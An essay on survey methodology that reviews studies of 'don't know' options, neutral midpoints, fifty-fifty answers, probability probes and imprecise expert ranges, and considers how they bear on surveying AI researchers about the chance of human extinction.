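The psychologist Delroy Paulhus's overclaiming method measures how much people exaggerate their knowledge by asking them to rate their familiarity with a list of names and terms, some of which don't exist. Suppose two people each claim to know 90% of the real terms, but one also claims to know 10% of the invented terms and the other claims 80%. The simplest scoring method subtracts the second percentage from the first, which gives 80 points for one person and 10 for the other. The first person's claims about the real terms are therefore more believable.

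Field asked AI professionals to rate their familiarity with technical ideas on five-point scales. Adding a few invented terms to a list like that would show how far to trust the ratings, but it would test only whether people report their knowledge honestly and accurately. Someone could recognise every real term and reject every fake one without being able to judge how likely an AI catastrophe is. The invented terms would also need careful design, because a specialist may mistake a plausible one for a real idea under a slightly different name.

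### Offering a "don't know" option

Few people say they don't know unless a question offers that answer. In a split-ballot experiment, researchers give randomly chosen halves of a sample different versions of a question to isolate the effect of the wording. The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser used this design in the 1970s to compare questions with and without an explicit "don't know" option. Smith reports that offering the option typically raised the share of people who chose it by 20 to 25 percentage points. In a 1978 test on the General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, 4.7% failed to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative when the interviewer did not mention "don't know", compared with 22.4% when the interviewer did.

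A don't-know filter encourages "don't know" answers more strongly than a don't-know option does, by asking people whether they have an opinion before asking what it is. With either method, it is hard to tell who the additional people saying "don't know" are. Schuman and Presser called them "floaters", because they give an opinion in one version of the question and say "don't know" in the other. Floaters may have no opinion and guess when "don't know" isn't offered, or they may have an opinion but choose "don't know" because it is less work.

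Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality* (2002), argued for laziness. Presser was one of the co-authors. They analysed nine experiments from three household surveys and found that four things made people more likely to choose "no opinion":

- having little education
- answering in secret instead of aloud
- reaching the question late in the survey
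- putting little effort into answering

The last two findings fit the theory of satisficing, which holds that people choose the first acceptable answer to save effort. People do not lose their opinions when they get tired. The finding on education is harder to interpret, because people with less schooling may have had fewer opinions on the topics. The effect of secrecy can also be explained in two ways. When nobody is listening, people may try less hard, or they may be more willing to admit ignorance.

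The strongest part of Krosnick and colleagues' case is a test of the answers that remained after some respondents chose "no opinion". Suppose that 70 people in 100 have a settled opinion and 30 guess between two options. If nobody can say "no opinion", about 85 of the 100 will give the same answer when asked again. Offering that option would raise the rate to 100% if it removed only the guessers, but would leave it at 85% if it removed guessers and opinion-holders in equal proportion. Krosnick and colleagues compared both consistency over time and sensitivity to a deliberate change in the question, and found that leaving the option out harmed neither. They concluded that "no opinion" options may lose some meaningful answers without improving data quality. Many polling organisations took their advice to leave the option out.

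The surveys dated from around 1990, when interviewers worked by telephone or in people's homes. Elkjær and Wlezien, in *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024), repeated the test online. They published their predictions before they collected the data, then asked 4,810 Americans whether they supported or opposed eight policies. Everyone could skip a question, but only a random half saw a "don't know" option.

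The half of respondents who weren't offered a "don't know" option left only 10 of 19,240 questions blank, or 0.05%. The other half skipped or chose "don't know" 2,868 times, or 15%. Their rate ranged from about 6% on the most familiar issues to 38.5% on the estate tax. One respondent saw the estate tax question twice, the second time without "don't know", and wrote in to call the second answer "forced and therefore invalid". Tomas is in the same position when he types 50 into a form that won't accept a blank, but the experiment suggests that allowing blanks would make little difference.

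The option's effect depended on the issue and the respondent. Across all eight questions, the balance between supporters and opponents moved by about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. That supports Krosnick and colleagues. Elkjær and Wlezien separated respondents by how many of five factual questions about politics they answered correctly. On the estate tax, people who got none or one right split almost evenly when they had no "don't know" option. When they had it, only 39% of those who took a side wanted to keep the tax. The option also shifted this group's answers by 7 points on abortion and 5.6 points on an infrastructure law. On the same questions, it barely moved the answers of people who got four or five right.

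Without a "don't know" option, some poorly informed people guess, and their guesses pull the result towards an even split. But on capital gains tax, border security and vaccine mandates, offering the option did not move the less informed group's answers away from an even split. Elkjær and Wlezien suggest that people without opinions may have used simple rules of thumb on those issues instead of guessing at random.

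Elkjær and Wlezien also asked everyone who took a side how sure they were. People who had a "don't know" option and did not use it were more confident, by 0.2 standard deviations on average and 0.6 on the estate tax. Elkjær and Wlezien count this against the satisficing theory, which gives no obvious reason for it. The result isn't decisive, because weakly held opinions take the most effort to put into words, so the least certain people may also be the most tempted to choose "don't know". High confidence was common in any case. Even on the estate tax, 79% of those who gave an opinion said they were fairly or extremely sure of it.

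The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that less informed people choose "don't know" more often. Krosnick and colleagues looked at the overall quality of the answers, where a small number of guessers would be hard to detect. Elkjær and Wlezien found guessers by looking at the people and topics for which guessing was most likely. Many respondents, including some with doctorates, are also likely to guess when asked about the chance of AI causing human extinction, so the case for offering "don't know" is stronger on that question than on abortion.

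### The middle of the scale

A "don't know" option does not identify everyone who lacks an opinion, because people can avoid admitting it by choosing a neutral answer on the scale. *Middle alternatives revisited* (Sturgis, Roberts and Smith, 2014) examines the answer "neither agree nor disagree", which is true both of someone with a balanced view and of someone with no view. In 2008, interviewers visited 3,113 British adults and asked each of them one of three questions, about the performance of the European Commission, the importance of nanotechnology to Britain, or whether the advantages of genetically modified food outweigh its dangers.

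The researchers then asked everyone who chose the midpoint whether they didn't really have an opinion, had an opinion "right in the middle", or neither. They asked people who answered "neither" to explain in their own words, and sorted the explanations.

| What people who chose the midpoint meant | European Commission | Nanotechnology | Modified food |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 79% | 84% | 69% |
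| An opinion in the middle | 18% | 13% | 26% |
| Unclear | 3% | 3% | 5% |

Asked about the European Commission, 29% of respondents volunteered that they didn't know, and 30% chose the midpoint. More than half had no view if we include the midpoint answers that really meant "don't know". Men and people interested in politics seemed significantly more favourable to the Commission in the raw data, but not after the researchers moved these hidden "don't know" answers out of the middle.

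Sturgis and colleagues found that, among people without an opinion, those who called themselves interested in politics or science were more likely to choose the midpoint and less likely to admit at the start that they had no opinion. On nanotechnology the difference fell just short of statistical significance. If laziness explained the midpoint, people with little interest in the topic should have chosen it most. Sturgis and colleagues think the motive is embarrassment, which is stronger for people who believe they ought to have a view.

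Respondents might have chosen the nearest answer on the printed card because "don't know" was not on it. To check, the researchers put two of the questions to a new sample of 2,084 people and printed "don't know" on the card for half of them. On the question about the European Commission, this raised "don't know" answers by 7 percentage points, but all of the increase came from people who would otherwise have said they were satisfied or dissatisfied. The number who chose the midpoint did not fall, and neither did the number who later admitted having no opinion. Offering the option and probing the midpoint therefore identify different people.

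Malhotra, Krosnick and Thomas had earlier concluded that people who chose the midpoint belonged there, because asking them which way they leaned did not make the measurements more valid. Their follow-up question could identify people with a hidden preference but not people with no preference, because it never offered that as an answer.

The probe may overstate how many people lack an opinion. "I don't really have an opinion on this issue" is an easy reply for someone who wants the interview to move on, and Sturgis and colleagues had no outside measure to check it against. They also chose obscure topics on purpose, to find enough people without opinions, so the percentages would be lower for a subject that people discuss every day. Still, follow-up questions were the only method in these experiments that distinguished between people who had given the same answer. Answers of 50% on a probability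 scale may also come from a mixture of people with and without an opinion.

### From the public to specialists

Specialists know more than the public, and in Elkjær and Wlezien's experiment the best-informed people gave much the same answers with or without a "don't know" option. But that experiment measured general political knowledge. Converse found that most people with a settled opinion on one policy had none on many others, and he described the electorate as a collection of small "issue publics", each concerned with its own issue. The research community is probably similar. On the question of extinction, an expert on image compression may be closer to the people who got one political question right out of five.

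Specialists also have more to lose by admitting ignorance. The British respondents who chose the middle option instead of saying "don't know" were those who felt they should have an opinion, and a researcher invited because of her publications has more reason to feel that than someone who answers the door to a pollster. In a 2010 study, Sturgis and Smith found that people who said they were interested in politics were the most likely to give opinions on fictitious issues. Feeling competent may therefore make the problem worse. Anonymity should help if the secret answers in Krosnick and colleagues' data were candid, and would do harm if they were careless, but their experiments don't settle which.

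People say "don't know" more readily when asked for a fact than when asked for an opinion, which Smith attributes to the fear that a wrong fact will expose a bluff. A survey question about AI and extinction looks like a question of fact, but nobody will be able to mark an answer wrong for decades. A specialist can therefore bluff without being caught, but may feel that ticking "don't know" admits a lack of competence.

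Converse believed that well-informed people have far fewer non-attitudes. He estimated from the voting records of members of Congress that about 18 in 20 would repeat their answers after two years, compared with 13 in 20 of the public. Smith points out that this is an inference, since Converse had repeated interviews with French politicians but not American ones. Even if the estimate is right, it may not apply to AI researchers, because politicians take and defend policy positions as part of their job, while few AI researchers have to defend a probability of extinction. Their answers may therefore be less stable than their education suggests.

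None of these experiments surveyed specialists or asked for the probability of something that has never happened. A direct test would be easy to add to a survey of AI researchers. Organisers could show "don't know" to a random half of the sample and ask everyone who answered 50% what they meant. If offering the option changed the distribution of the remaining answers mainly among people who scored badly on a short test of the relevant arguments, that would point to guessing. If it changed the distribution equally among those who scored well, either busy people were using the option to skip the work, or some of the competent respondents thought the evidence didn't support a number.

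The experiments on the public could not have detected that last group, because researchers did not ask anyone whether the missing knowledge was their own or everybody's. Elkjær and Wlezien's respondents had one "don't know" box for both. In the British study, Tomas would have had to reject "no opinion" and "right in the middle", and then explain himself to the interviewer. On genetically modified food, 13 people who did this said they didn't have sufficient information. Some of them may have meant they hadn't read about the subject, and others that the science was incomplete. The coders counted all 13 as having no opinion.

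## Experiments on probability answers

When people bet, they seem to notice whether only they lack the relevant knowledge or everybody does. Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, offered 184 people a choice of two bets on a share picked at random from the Wall Street Journal. One bet paid $5 for guessing whether the price would rise or fall the next day. The other paid $5 for guessing which way it had moved the day before, without looking it up. Someone who knows nothing about the share has about the same chance of winning either bet. But 67% preferred to bet on the next day's price, which nobody could know, rather than the previous day's, which anyone who had read the newspaper would know.

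### Betting on one's own judgment

Heath and Tversky proposed that people prefer betting on their own judgment to betting on a chance event that they consider equally likely when they feel knowledgeable about the subject, and prefer the chance event otherwise. Their competence hypothesis is about felt competence, which depends on how much people think they know compared with what there is to know. Their main explanation is credit and blame. A football fan can take credit for a correct prediction and call a wrong one an upset, while someone who knows nothing about football gets no credit for a lucky guess and looks ignorant after a wrong one.

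In their first experiment, 55 students answered 30 general-knowledge questions with four possible answers each and rated their confidence in each answer from 25%, a pure guess, to 100%. They could then bet on their answer or on a draw from a bag of 100 numbered chips. The draw's odds matched the student's confidence, so a student who was 75% sure had 75 winning chips in the bag. Students who trusted their ratings had no reason to prefer either bet, but those who disliked ambiguity should have chosen the bag every time, because its odds are exact and a judgment is always somewhat vague.

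Students' choices depended on their confidence. Those who played for money bet on their own answer 29% of the time when their confidence was 50% or lower, and 55% of the time when it was 75% or higher. Among students who took part for course credit, the figures were 22% and 69%. Heath and Tversky then repeated the experiment with a bag whose chance of winning was six percentage points higher than the student's stated confidence. Students who were 75% confident still bet on their own answer 70% of the time.

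The students' accuracy did not justify this preference. The paid group's average confidence was 60%, but they answered only 47% of the questions correctly, and students overestimated their accuracy most when they were most confident. They therefore favoured their own answers in the cases where the bag offered a better chance of winning.

Confidence and knowledge usually rise together on questions like these, so Heath and Tversky looked for cases where one is high and the other low. A film enthusiast may know a great deal about this year's Oscar contenders and still give her best guess only a 30% chance. They asked 108 students to predict 12 future events of this kind. When students gave their own prediction less than an even chance, they chose to bet on it 61% of the time if they felt they knew the subject well, and 36% of the time if they did not.

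In another experiment, Heath and Tversky asked 110 psychology students to rate their knowledge of politics and football, and recruited 23 who felt strong in one and weak in the other. These students predicted 40 events, half in each subject, and gave a probability for each prediction. They then ranked sets of three bets with the same stated probability.

| Bet | Average rank (1 = favourite) | How often it would have won |
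|---|---|---|
| Prediction in the student's strong subject | 1.64 | 60% |
| Draw from the bag | 2.12 | 69% |
| Prediction in the student's weak subject | 2.23 | 64% |

The bets the students liked most won least often, because the students overestimated themselves more in the subject they felt they knew well. Willingness to bet money on an opinion is therefore poor evidence of competence. The students had only called themselves knowledgeable, so the result does not show that real specialists judge badly.

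The same problem affects ranges. Heath and Tversky asked 93 people for ranges that they were 80% sure contained quantities such as the driving distance from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Most preferred betting on their own range to a lottery with an 80% chance of winning, but those bets won only 69% of the time, because the ranges were too narrow.

In the last experiment, 68 students priced tickets that paid $15 if a statement was true, instead of giving probabilities. Some statements concerned undergraduate housing at Stanford, where the students studied, and at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas. For the statement that more than 70% of the Las Vegas undergraduates had campus housing, the median price was $3. For the opposite statement, it was $7. Dividing by $15 gives lower probabilities of 20% and 47%, so the first statement has a range of 20% to 53%. The corresponding Stanford prices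 were $7.50 and $10, which give lower probabilities of 50% and 67%. Those add up to more than 100%, which no set of probabilities allows.

These are rough conversions, since different students priced each ticket and many people pay less than a gamble is worth because they dislike risk. But a researcher who took the range of 33 percentage points at face value would conclude that the evidence on housing in Las Vegas is ambiguous, even though the university's housing office could look up the figure. Across the experiment's 12 pairs of questions, the average price was $7.12 for tickets on familiar subjects and $5.96 for tickets on unfamiliar ones. A ticket on a coin toss was priced at $7.

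In most early tests of the competence hypothesis, people who bet on themselves also had some control over the outcome. Moore (2010) and three colleagues ran three experiments that separated felt competence from control and from the source of the ambiguity. They found strong evidence that dislike of ambiguity and felt competence affect choices independently. In one experiment, participants preferred a chance event with known odds to a bet on their own ability when the vagueness in the ability bet came from chance rather than self-doubt. A specialist who hesitates to commit to a probability of AI catastrophe may therefore be reacting to ambiguous evidence, to a feeling that she lacks competence, or to both.

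### Comparison with a clearer bet or a better-informed person

In 1995 Tversky and the psychologist Craig Fox suggested the comparative ignorance hypothesis, which holds that people avoid an ambiguous bet mainly when they feel ignorant by comparison, because they compare the bet with a clearer one or themselves with someone who knows more. Otherwise, they pay little attention to how vague the evidence is. This would explain why the choice between Ellsberg's urns produces such a strong effect, since the player sees both urns at once.

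*Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Phenomenon* (Arlo-Costa and Helzner, 2005) describes one of Fox and Tversky's studies, in which 141 Stanford undergraduates priced tickets that paid $100 if a chip of a particular colour came out of a bag. The two bags had the same make-up as Ellsberg's two urns. Some students priced a ticket for only one bag, and others priced tickets for both. Arlo-Costa and Helzner then ran a similar test with a $55 ticket and 97 students at Carnegie Mellon University, in two pairs of groups. Each group saw only one bag before setting its first price.

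| Who set the prices | Known bag | Unknown bag |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, a separate group for each bag | $17.94 | $18.42 |
| Stanford, one group for both bags | $24.34 | $14.85 |
| Carnegie Mellon, first pair of separate groups | $15.33 | $5.42 |
| Carnegie Mellon, second pair of separate groups | $13.65 | $6.40 |

At Stanford, people priced the ambiguous bag lower only when they priced both bags. At Carnegie Mellon, the gap was large even without a comparison, which Arlo-Costa and Helzner take as support for Ellsberg's view that people respond to vagueness itself. They assigned whole classes rather than individual students to each group, so differences between classes could have affected the prices, though such differences are less likely to have produced the same gap twice.

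Fox and Tversky had anticipated this kind of result. They pointed out that someone who sees only the unknown bag may think of a 50–50 bag unprompted, especially if they have seen a similar puzzle before. That may be true, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because researchers cannot observe the comparisons people make in their heads.

Other tests have had mixed results. In *Explaining attitudes towards ambiguity*, Dolan and Jones had 93 people value gambles at different levels of likelihood and found no support for the hypothesis. The experiments in *Ambiguity in Individual Choice and Market Environments* extended the question to market outcomes and supported the hypothesis.

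Later research has turned to whether people think anyone could know the answer. Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum (2021) propose that people dislike betting when they are relatively ignorant only to the extent that they consider the uncertainty knowable, and report preregistered experiments with urns and real events that support this. Daniel Chen, in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference*, changed Ellsberg's experiment so that the ambiguity remained but nobody had better information than the player. His subjects then preferred the ambiguous bet.

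If these last results hold up, reluctance to commit to a number depends partly on whom the respondent has in mind. A computer scientist who pictures safety researchers answering the same survey may hold back, while one who thinks the future of AI is unknowable to everyone may answer freely. Lena fills in her form alone, with no reminder that other people have studied the question for years, so she may not feel ignorant. A survey that relies on respondents to exclude themselves would probably screen out more people like her if it mentioned those specialists first.

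### Fifty-fifty

Surveys seldom ask people to bet. They ask for a percentage, and respondents answer 50 much more often than nearby numbers such as 40 and 60. These answers would be about equally common if everyone used the scale numerically. Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, calls the excess of 50s a robust finding of surveys that ask for probabilities. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that some people write 50 because they have the phrase "fifty-fifty" in mind, which in everyday speech can mean "I really don't know", and not because they are reporting a probability.

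The spike doesn't prove this, because 50 is also a round number and some events do have even odds. Gouret checked individual answers against what the same person had said moments before. He used an American survey from 1999 to 2001 that asked people to imagine $1,000 in a diversified mutual fund, a pooled investment in many shares. Interviewers asked for the lowest and highest values the investment might have a year later, then for the chance that it would be worth more than each of four amounts selected by a formula.

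A respondent who gave $600 as the lowest value and $1,100 as the highest would then have to give the chance that the value was more than $500. The answer should be close to 100%, so a reply of 50% would contradict the respondent's own lowest value. For 70% of respondents, the first amount they were asked about was no higher than their lowest value, so Gouret could run this check on most of the sample while treating "lowest" and "highest" as only rough limits.

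He concluded that at least 65% of the 50s contained no information, but those 50s made up at most 70% of the uninformative answers he found. Most of the rest were other multiples of five or ten. A researcher who discards every 50 therefore loses some real judgments and keeps many uninformative answers. The check also does not distinguish respondents who know nothing about the stock market from those who know plenty but are not trying.

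Gouret's method works for quantities and dates, where people can give a lowest and highest value, so it could be applied to questions about when AI will reach some level of ability. A researcher who says that 2035 is the earliest plausible year for a milestone, but gives a 50% chance of reaching it by 2030, has made the same mistake as the investor. The method can't be used on the probability that extinction ever happens, because extinction either happens or it doesn't.

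In 2008, the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of Americans over 50, took a more direct approach. When respondents gave a 50% chance that mutual fund shares would rise, the interviewer asked whether they thought a rise and a fall were about equally likely or were unsure about the chances. Analysts then excluded those who said they were unsure. Gouret objects that this treats only answers of 50% as suspect. Excluding these respondents also discards information that a survey on AI risk would need, because Tomas and Lena would both say they were unsure.

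### Probing a number

Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019), in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, added a more detailed set of questions to the same study in 2016. They analysed the answers of 1,255 people without dementia who had agreed to estimate their chance of developing it.

1. The interviewer asked for the percent chance of developing dementia at some time in the future, on a scale from 0 to 100.
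2. If the respondent gave a number, the interviewer asked whether it was exact, or whether the respondent was rounding or approximating.
3. If it was not exact, the interviewer asked for the chance again, this time without rounding, and said that a respondent who was uncertain could give a range, such as "between 30 and 40 percent".

When people said "don't know", the interviewer asked whether they felt uncertain about the chances or meant something else, and offered a range only to those who felt uncertain. Some respondents gave a range as their first answer, and the interviewer then asked them for a single number.

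Of the respondents, 34.8% said their number was exact. Another 14.3% had rounded and could give a single, more careful number, and 46.5% ended with a range. The remaining 4.4% gave answers that didn't fit any of these groups. The median range was 20 percentage points wide, and a tenth of the ranges were at least 80 points wide.

| First answer | Exact | Rounded, then a single number | Rounded, then a range |
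|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.3% | 8.3% | 15.5% |
| 50% | 27.9% | 23.6% | 47.6% |

The second row is evidence against the fifty-fifty explanation. If people who answered 50 mainly meant that they had no idea, they should have given ranges more often than everyone else, and wider ones. But they gave ranges about as often as the whole sample, and their ranges were no wider.

This seems to conflict with Gouret's finding that most 50s are empty, but the two tests measure different things. Gouret looked for contradictions, while Giustinelli and colleagues took people's answers after the probes as their true beliefs. Someone who improvises 50% and then improvises "40 to 60" appears in their data as having a fairly narrow range. They also compared the 50s only with other answers, many of which Gouret found to be empty too. The topics may also matter, since older people have probably thought more about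 dementia than about next year's share prices.

Some respondents seem to have improvised. Among those who gave a number and then a range, 31% gave a range that did not contain their first number. Giustinelli and colleagues interpret the first number as a quick, error-prone version of a belief that the range expresses properly. That is plausible for people who stopped to think when the interviewer returned to the question, but people with no belief to report would also give two answers that don't match. Of those who gave a range unprompted, over 90% later chose a single number inside it, so volunteering a range may be a better sign that a person has thought about the question.

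The probes would improve a survey on AI risk by showing that Ruth's 50% is a considered number, exact or lightly rounded, and that Tomas's 50% stands in for a very wide range.

However, the probes record only the form of a person's belief, and Lena could choose any form. In the dementia data, 34.6% of the people who called their answer exact said that their chance of developing dementia was 0%. The medical studies that Giustinelli and colleagues cite put the lifetime risk for comparable groups of Americans between about 14% and 37%, and doctors have no test that rules the disease out for a healthy person. Around 150 respondents were therefore precise, certain and almost surely wrong, yet judged by the probes alone, they seem to understand the question best.

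Giving a range doesn't show that a respondent is ignorant either. Respondents with more education were more likely to hold imprecise probabilities, and less likely to be just rounding. They may have known how little anyone can say about one person's risk, or they may just have been more comfortable with ranges. Scores on a test of mental ability were not significantly related to whether people gave an exact number, a rounded one or a range. The interviewers did not ask what a range was based on, so the data don't show which ranges were informed and which were guesses.

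### Percentages and odds

Probes can only refine the number a respondent has already given, and the way researchers ask for that number can greatly affect it. In a survey on threats to humanity's existence, published in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the percent chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5%, or 1 in 20. The researchers also asked for odds in the form "1 in X", after giving examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The median fell to 1 in 15 million. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, points out that the two medians differ by a factor of 750,000.

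The researchers changed the format and the examples at the same time, so the comparison does not show which mattered more. A box for percentages suggests whole numbers, and the smallest whole number above zero is already 1 in 100. In a "1 in X" box, people can write any number of zeros, and anyone who considers extinction less likely than a death by lightning has to write more than 300,000. The percentage box may have pulled answers up and the lightning example may have pulled them down, so the lower median is not necessarily the better one.

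Many people probably held a belief in words, such as "very unlikely", and converted it to whatever scale the form provided. Connacher Murphy, who works with the institute, replied to Bouchard that the result reflects a difficulty with measuring low probabilities and should not be confused with the general influence of question wording. Even so, respondents who had a settled opinion and understood small probabilities would give similar answers in both formats. The median moved so far that many respondents must have lacked one or the other.

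If AI researchers make the same mistake, the median of 5% in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI could stand for a far smaller chance. Katja Grace, who leads that survey, gives reasons to doubt this in the AI Impacts *FAQ*. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and Grace asks what 10% or 50% would mean if 5% really means less than 1%. It would be odd for the true answers to include many above 10% and hardly any around 5%.

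She points out that she knows of only one instance of the effect, which she considers extreme and surprising. Even if other researchers reproduced it among highly numerate people, she argues, they would still have to show that the "1 in X" answers were more reliable. She also argues that if examples of rare events reliably lowered people's estimates, those who think about AI risk for long enough would come across such examples and lower theirs. But in her data, respondents who had given a lot of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave numbers similar to, though somewhat higher than, those of respondents who had thought about them less.

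Grace's argument about whole numbers also applies to the public, which weakens it. Members of the public with a tiny probability in mind should also have entered 0 or 1, yet their median was 5%. If, as Grace could reply, they had no tiny probability in mind until they saw the lightning example, then they probably had no particular probability in mind when they wrote 5% either, and the same may be true of some AI researchers.

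The dementia study offers some direct evidence on how people round small chances. Among respondents who admitted to rounding and then gave a single careful number, those who ended near zero had first said between 10% and 20% on average. Only about eight people in this group ended at exactly zero, and the respondents were older Americans judging their own health, not scientists. Still, people who mean almost no chance sometimes first give a number well above 1%.

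The argument from reflection is also open to question. People who already worry about AI are more likely to spend time thinking about it, so they may have held their higher estimates before they did that thinking. Grace's point about the rest of the distribution is the hardest to answer. A conversion error could turn a tiny probability into 5%, but it is hard to see how it could explain all the researchers who wrote 10%, 20% or 50%.

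She accepts that many of the 0% and 1% entries probably stand for tiny fractions of a percent. As she says, this cannot affect the median and hardly affects the mean. But it matters for judging how sceptical the sceptics are, because a 1% chance of extinction would justify great expense, much more than a 0.0001% chance would.

Grace could test this by giving a random half of the AI researchers a "1 in X" box and varying whether respondents saw examples of rare events, examples of common events or no examples. If the median stayed near 5%, the format and examples would have affected the researchers' answers less than the public's, but the researchers would not necessarily be better informed. The 5% figure has been in the news since the first survey in 2016, and a respondent who remembered it could convert it to 1 in 20 without having any view on extinction.

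## Expert panels that record the two separately

Survey organisers can let people who have no view on human extinction drop out, since no answer format can supply one. They can also give those who stay a way to report that the evidence is unclear. Panels of climate scientists, economists and philosophers have all worked roughly like this.

### How the climate study worked

Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, asked 52 experts about tipping points, where a little extra warming can transform part of the climate system. Because data were scarce and models were poor, they asked for a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number. The experts each completed a computer questionnaire alone between October 2005 and April 2006.

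1. Each expert chose which events to comment on. The organisers encouraged everyone to keep to their own field.
2. Experts rated their expertise on each chosen event from 1 ("active researcher") to 4 ("leading expert").
3. They either agreed to give probabilities or declined. They could decline because a probability was not appropriate, or because they thought the event would not be dangerous.
4. Those who agreed considered three levels of warming: below 2°C, 2–4°C, and above 4°C, all relative to 2000. At each level they said whether the event was more likely to be triggered than not, ruled out verbal descriptions of its likelihood that didn't fit their view, and gave a lower and an upper probability.

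The software checked each person's answers for contradictions. The organisers then sent round the anonymous results and let everyone revise their answers. Lam and Majszak note in *Climate tipping points and expert judgment* that nobody pressed the experts to agree.

In a survey like this, Lena could skip any event she knew nothing about. Tomas could choose an event he had studied and then decline to give a probability or give a very wide range.

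### Why experts declined

| Event | Gave ranges | Declined: probability not appropriate | Declined: event not dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic overturning circulation (a system of ocean currents) shuts down | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| Greenland ice sheet melts | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrates | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| At least half of the Amazon rainforest dies back | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| El Niño conditions in the Pacific become more persistent | 10 | 3 | 1 |

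One more expert gave probabilities only for an earlier definition of the El Niño event, which brings the total to 81 responses. If all 52 experts had commented on all five events, there would have been 260. Experts could leave an event out without explaining why, so those who did include people from other fields and probably some who were short of time.

The experts declined to give a probability in 17 of the 81 responses (21%), and nine of the 52 experts gave no probabilities at all. Lack of knowledge is not among the reasons Kriegler and colleagues list for declining, presumably because experts who knew too little about an event had already left it out.

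Some experts declined to answer because model results were inconclusive, so their report of ambiguous evidence appears in the data as a refusal. Others answered despite the same evidence. On El Niño, two experts who gave ranges cited comparisons of climate models that showed no consistent trend. A researcher who looked only at the width of the ranges would therefore miss some of the ambiguity.

Others declined because they thought the event very unlikely. They had a definite opinion and could have expressed it as a range of, say, 0 to 5%. Leaving them out makes the experts as a whole look more worried than they were.

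The seven refusals in the last column have little to do with probability. One expert thought even the fastest melting of Greenland would take 600 years, too slow to be dangerous. That expert could probably have given a useful range but wasn't asked for one. Lam and Majszak argue that deciding which changes matter to society requires value judgements outside climate scientists' expertise. A survey on AI risk would lose answers in the same way if respondents had to agree that an outcome was catastrophic before they could say how likely it was.

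### Wide ranges from specialists

A third of all the ranges covered at least half of the scale from 0 to 100%, and several covered nearly all of it. The share was 38% among "core experts", so people who felt they knew the subject gave no narrower ranges. Core experts on an event were those who rated their knowledge of it highest among the events, with an adjustment for closely related events, so they did not necessarily know it very well. Only one of the 13 people who gave ranges for Greenland rated themselves a leading expert, and five of the ten who gave ranges for the Amazon chose the lowest rating.

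A very wide range could have come from either Tomas or Lena if a survey had sent the question to everyone. In the climate study, it came from a researcher who had chosen the topic and could have skipped it, so the range is better evidence of ambiguity. Some experts also explained why they were uncertain about West Antarctica, citing the lack of data on how large the ice sheet was in earlier warm periods and doubts about whether it was still adjusting to long-past changes.

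The ranges were also informative, though wide. Experts set the lower bound at zero in 71% of cases at the lowest level of warming, but in only 10% at the highest. With the most warming, most experts put the lower bound for every event above 10%, and for Greenland and the Amazon most put it above 50%. Raising the probabilities with warming doesn't take much expertise, but a lower bound above 50% is a strong claim.

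The widths of the ranges overstate the ambiguity somewhat, partly because of the question experts were asked. Each level of warming covered many possible temperature paths, and experts had to decide for themselves what would happen to the climate after 2200. Kriegler and colleagues acknowledge that a range may include this variation as well as doubt about the event.

The second is a prompt that Lam and Majszak describe. To counter overconfidence, the questionnaire asked experts to imagine a colleague 20 years in the future judging their work, which was meant to make them more cautious and widen their ranges. The main findings use the lower ends of those ranges, so the prompt makes the findings more conservative. But readers can't directly compare the widths with those from a survey that didn't use the prompt. Comparing core experts with the rest is safer because both groups saw the same prompt.

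The volunteers may also have been more worried about tipping points than other climate scientists. But their answers varied widely, and an earlier study found similar disagreement in face-to-face interviews with 12 scientists about the Atlantic circulation. Five of the 12 later took part in the tipping-point study. Among the interviewees who thought a shutdown was possible, estimates of its probability at the highest level of warming ranged from 5% to 95%.

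### Combining the ranges

Officials usually want one figure for the whole panel. Kriegler and colleagues averaged only the core experts' lower probabilities and, separately, their upper probabilities. They had no past forecasts to show which experts judged best.

Suppose one expert gives a range of 10% to 50% and another gives 40% to 90%. If both count equally, the combined range is 25% to 70%. But the first expert may be a much better judge than the second, or a much worse one. If each expert's share of the weight could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, the lower end of the range could fall to 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 40% = 17.5%, and the upper end could rise to 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%. If either expert might deserve all the weight, the combined range is 10% to 90%.

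Kriegler and colleagues made all three calculations. They then worked out the probability of triggering at least one of the five events, allowing for how one event could make another more or less likely. Under medium warming, the lower probability was 36% with equal weights and 16% with the most flexible weights. Under high warming, the figures were 69% and 56%. The upper probabilities were close to 100% in nearly every case, so they ruled out almost nothing.

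The gap between 36% and 16% represents doubt about which experts are competent. The experts' own ranges, which represent doubt about the evidence, are the same in both calculations. Kriegler and colleagues published both figures, so readers can tell the two kinds of doubt apart, which they couldn't do from the 16% alone.

Lam and Majszak find this a reasonable way to combine ranges, though they stress that every method has drawbacks. They also discuss the concern that scientists learn from models shaped by other scientists' judgements, which can make a whole field overconfident. Changing the weights given to each expert would not correct an error that all the experts share.

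### "Uncertain" and "no opinion"

The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business has polled a panel of leading American economists since 2011. Panel members read a statement about policy and choose from "strongly agree", "agree", "uncertain", "disagree", "strongly disagree" and "no opinion". Anyone who gives an answer other than "no opinion" also rates their confidence from 1 to 10.

Soon after the panel began, the blog Adam Smith, Esq. explained that "uncertain" is for economists who know the subject well and find the evidence ambiguous, and "no opinion" is for those who don't feel qualified to judge. A survey on AI risk needs almost exactly these two answers. But the panel's published guide, the Clark Center Forum's *Methodology*, explains only how to calculate the results and interpret words such as "substantial", and doesn't define either answer.

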